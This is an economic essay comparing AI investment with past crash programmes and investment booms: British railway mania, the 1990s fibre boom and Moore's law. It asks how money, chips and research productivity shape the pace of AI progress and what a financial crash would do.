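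Building chips and data centres is engineering, so the wartime plants are a reasonable guide to how quickly a determined government could add computing power. Finding better algorithms is less predictable, and the NIH may be the better guide there. However, AI researchers have an advantage over most medical researchers because they can often measure within hours or days whether a change has helped.

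The most important difference is that better AI can give a company more and better AI researchers, whereas none of the earlier programmes could produce its own researchers. Where trained people are the main constraint, as they seem to have been at the NIH, this difference is a strong reason to expect a faster effect in AI. It matters much less where the constraint is a factory or a trial. An AI company that has run short of chips is more like the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money on production plants.

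AI also starts from a much higher level of spending than Apollo, whose budget could rise tenfold because it began small. Worldwide AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about a third of US GDP.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (July 2025) considered a US national project with a budget of $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP that the whole of NASA received at Apollo's peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the trend at the time. The four largest cloud companies will together spend about three times that annual budget in 2026.

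A government could still pool the chips that companies now use separately. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would bring the largest training run forward by about a year. Pooling would not increase the total supply of chips.

A government can also get its project supplied before others. The Manhattan Project had top priority for scarce materials, and US law still allows the government to put some orders ahead of others. This could greatly reduce how long one AI project waits for supplies, mostly because everyone else would wait longer.

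Berg and Ho acknowledge that money and priority might not be enough, because the intermediate tests before a much larger training run take time.

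## What private investment booms did to the pace of progress

Private companies are paying for most of AI's expansion, so past private investment booms may be a closer guide than government crash programmes. A boom can add capacity, lower prices for users and make the technology improve faster, but it need not do all three. If a city buys 500 more buses of a model it already runs, it can carry more people and may cut fares, but the buses are no better than before. The pace of AI research depends mostly on whether the technology improves faster, which past booms brought about less reliably than extra capacity or lower prices.

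### Britain's railways in the 1840s

According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), investors put about £44 million into British railways in 1847, almost as much as the government's whole budget. Nearly all of this money came from individuals. GDP was between £460 million and £600 million, so railway investment equaled 7–10% of it. The four largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP.

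Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the number of miles Parliament authorised each year is a good record of investors' enthusiasm. Building usually started about a year after approval and took several more years. The table shows the approvals alongside industry figures from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Building cost per mile | Yearly revenue per mile |
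|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £35,700 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £35,000 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £31,800 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £31,700 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £35,200 | £2,080 |

The railway boom added capacity. The network tripled between 1844 and 1851, although companies had by then built only about 4,000 of the 8,000 or more miles that Parliament approved (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*).

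Investors did badly. Promoters had told them that a mile of line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, a return of 10% before running costs. The new lines cost £30,000–40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000–1,500, a return of 2.5–5% before running costs. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Many people blamed fraud, but Odlyzko argues that false accounts only hid the poor returns for a while.

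It is harder to tell whether the boom made travel cheaper. Revenue per mile fell by about a third, but mainly because the new lines had less traffic. Revenue on the old lines seems to have held up, so there is no sign that competition forced fares down sharply.

There is also little sign that railway building improved faster during the boom. At the end of 1844 *The Times* claimed that engineers had learned enough to build the existing railways for half of what they had cost. Engineers then built thousands of miles of railway during the boom, yet a mile cost about as much in 1851 as in 1844. Expensive land and high building standards explain part of this, so cost is an imperfect measure of engineering skill, and it leaves out any improvement in the trains.

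Britain did eventually use a much larger network, about 20,000 miles by 1914. But the historian Mark Casson designed an alternative that would have provided the same service with 13,000 miles and saved about a quarter of the construction cost. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts that estimate and traces much of the waste to a mistake about demand. In the 1840s almost everyone expected railways to make money by linking big cities, so companies built straight lines that bypassed the towns between them, but most traffic turned out to be short journeys. Casson thinks government planning would have prevented much of the waste. Odlyzko doubts it, because the planners also favored straight lines.

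### American fibre in the 1990s

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the US telecommunications boom that began in 1997 to changes in technology and regulation. The most important new technology let one glass fibre carry many signals at once, each on a different wavelength of light. The first such systems went on sale in 1996, just as the public was discovering the World Wide Web.

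*Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* (Hecht) describes how a wrong figure for internet growth misled the industry. Internet traffic may have doubled every three months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but analysts, journalists and the US regulator kept repeating that figure for years. AT&T's internet traffic only doubled in the whole of 1997. Over three years, traffic grows 4,096-fold if it doubles every three months but only eightfold if it doubles every year, so a company that planned for the higher rate would have built about 500 times the capacity it needed.

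Companies spent some $30 billion laying 90 million miles of fibre, according to NYU's Stern business school. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks closer to $100 billion. In 2001, *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, in the Deseret News, reported that nearly all the fibre was unused. That figure overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part, and a company that expects any growth has good reason to put in more strands than it needs at first.

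Unlike the railway boom, the telecom boom clearly lowered prices, although customers gained at investors' expense. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that the price of a long-distance circuit fell by 50–70% a year between 1998 and 2003.

Fibre-optic technology also improved quickly. One measure of progress is the amount of data a fibre carries per second multiplied by the distance it travels. In 1996 the best laboratory result was a trillion bits a second over 150 kilometres. By 1998 the same rate was possible over 600 kilometres, a fourfold gain in two years. In 2001 the French company Alcatel sent three trillion bits a second over 7,380 kilometres, a 37-fold gain in three years. On this measure, the pace of progress rose from about twofold to more than threefold a year as investment surged.

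Three record results are weak evidence, and the main inventions came before the boom. Some of the extra research was wasteful. Registration for the technical sessions of the industry's main conference quadrupled between 1998 and 2001, but Hecht recalls that too many of the companies exhibiting there offered nearly identical products. Alcatel's result far exceeded what any customer needed that year.

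The faster pace of research ended with the boom. Noam reports that telecommunications companies halved their investment after the crash and that their research "withered", while use of the networks kept growing by more than 10% a year. Surviving companies could bring an unused strand of fibre into service for a fraction of the cost of digging a new trench. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* credits this spare fibre with two decades of falling bandwidth prices, which helped make cloud computing possible. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, later reported that companies were busy laying new fibre again.

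### Forty years of Moore's law

Investment in semiconductors grew for decades instead of surging and collapsing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on computer chips by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This partly adjusts for differences in talent, because less able researchers tend to earn less. Research productivity is the growth rate of transistor counts divided by research effort.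 Since the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year (with continuous compounding) while effort rose 18-fold, productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by half about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. It was eightfold when Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each company's research that its patents linked to semiconductors, and 352-fold when they counted only spending by Intel and its rival AMD. Allowing for duplicated work makes the fall smaller. If λ, the exponent for duplication, is 0.75 instead of 1, an 18-fold fall becomes about ninefold.

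Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. This is a fair objection to Bloom and colleagues' title, but it matters less for the pace of progress, which people normally measure in percentages or doublings.

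Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold figure could disappear. They start from the eightfold estimate, then suppose that half of semiconductor research had nothing to do with transistor density, which leaves a fourfold rise. If the average researcher also had a quarter as many ideas, because the most talented people had moved into software, effective research would not have risen at all. The last two steps are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues' use of transistor count, on the other hand, makes the rise look smaller. The blog Nintil points out that this is the most favourable measure of Moore's law, because other measures of chip progress have slowed down.

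### Why better chips did not make progress accelerate

The data also give an estimate of r, the return to research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. The other ways of counting research spending give values from about 2.5 to 7, and the critics' adjustments would raise r further. All these values are well above 1, the threshold for an explosion, yet the pace of progress hardly changed in four decades.

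The threshold applies only if better technology brings a proportional increase in research effort, as it would if AI did all the research. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, but research effort grew only 18-fold, and companies had to pay for the extra research.

Better chips helped engineers design the next ones by running the design and testing software. Measured research productivity already includes this help, along with anything else that made researchers more effective, and it still fell. Faster computers speed up the calculations in chip design much more than they speed up manufacturing. Soft Machines' *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation* explains that many more problems arise as the parts of a chip approach the size of atoms. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years and now exceeds $10 billion.

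More money could still have sped up progress. Suppose λ was 1 and companies had suddenly doubled their research effort, then let it grow at the usual rate. By the law of progress, chips would at first have improved twice as fast. The pace would still have been 50% above normal after six years and 25% above normal after about thirteen. Real companies would have gained less if they could not find enough good engineers or had to wait for new factories.

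The steady pace may also have been partly deliberate. Companies often treated the two-year doubling as a target, so they had reason to spend enough to meet it and less reason to beat it. The pace stayed steady because investment grew about as fast as the work got harder.

### Whether money was the constraint

A forecast of AI progress based on these cases assumes that money limited progress before each boom. That was only sometimes true. In 1846 British railways had more money than profitable places to spend it. By 1860 the reverse was true, and *Railway mania of the 1860s* describes the situation as "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." In American telecommunications, new technology and new rules came before the boom, and investment then far exceeded demand. Chip companies did need more money every year, but mainly because the problems kept getting harder.

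AI companies in late 2026 are in a better position than the fibre companies were, because they are short of capacity rather than customers. More money can therefore add useful chips, though suppliers limit how fast. But a shortage today is weak evidence about demand in two years, when a data centre ordered now would open.

The fibre companies also had trouble estimating total demand. AT&T had published its traffic figures when it was a monopoly, but once it had competitors, each company kept its figures secret and nobody knew the total. Forecasters of AI demand, who rely on rough proxies, have a similar problem.

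### Capacity that doubles as research equipment

The comparison with AI also assumes that the new capacity helped researchers, which was mostly untrue in these booms. More railway track did not help anyone design a better engine. Unused fibre did not help the laboratories developing the next generation of equipment, which gained from the boom only while investors were willing to fund them. Chips were a partial exception because engineers used them to design new chips, but they needed only a tiny share of the chips that factories made.

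AI differs most from the earlier cases in that the chips that serve customers can also do research. If a company divides its chips equally between customers and research, and customers' use then falls by half, it can give its researchers 50% more computing power. With labour unchanged, equal weights on labour and compute, and σ at 1, research effort rises by about 22%. Overbuilding could therefore lead an AI company to do more research, which was never true of a railway company.

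An AI company that earned less from customers would still have to pay for its chips. If it rented them, it might have to give them up, and another company could then rent them cheaply. The research would continue only if some company still had the money and staff to do it.

### What a financial crash would stop

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but spending on construction peaked two years later, and the network more than doubled between 1846 and 1850. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. New investment almost stopped in the early 1850s, but according to Odlyzko, another boom in the 1860s took about as much capital as the one in the 1840s. The crash thus delayed further building by about a decade.

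The telecommunications crash hurt research much more than it hurt use of the networks. JDS Uniphase, a leading maker of optical equipment, cut its staff to less than half its peak. Global Crossing went bankrupt with $12 billion of debt and its shareholders lost their money, but the worldwide fibre network it had built remained.

AI companies would probably suffer in a similar way, since many depend on outside investors and a growing share of the money is borrowed. But as AI takes over research, a company that can't afford to keep all its scientists could, unlike JDS Uniphase, still run AI researchers on chips it already owns, as long as it could pay for electricity and the people it still needed.

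Those chips would not last as long as track or fibre. Suppose that purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, every chip works for six years, and all buying then stops. About 60% of the computing power would be in chips less than a year old, so 84% of it would still be running after four years, but none would be after six. Research would immediately lose most of its growth in computing power, but it would lose very little of its existing capacity for several years. During those years, progress would have to come mainly from better software, and whether it sped up or slowed down would depend on the disputed value of r.

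Chips lose value long before they stop working. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year and rental prices fall to match, a chip is worth 67% of its original price after one year, 30% after three and 9% after six. A shortage can delay this decline, as it did in spring 2026.

Fibre lasts for decades, but its first owners' investment still lost value faster than AI chips normally do. If circuit prices fall by 60% a year, a circuit earns only 6% of its original price after three years. However, better equipment at each end lets an old fibre carry many more circuits. Better software also lets an old chip do more work, but it improves new chips too, so the old chip still falls behind.

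Owners of AI chips therefore have less time to wait for demand to catch up. Railway investors could wait after an earlier boom in the mid-1830s. Their shares fell at first, but Odlyzko points out that by 1844 the lines had earned them more than government bonds would have. A chip bought five years too early would be worth about a seventh of its purchase price by the time demand caught up.

Companies replace chips within about six years, so buying the wrong kind is a shorter-lived mistake than planning a railway badly. Britain was still running trains on badly planned routes in 1914. Data centre buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so after a crash, a new owner could fill them with newer chips and avoid most of the two-year wait for a large data centre.
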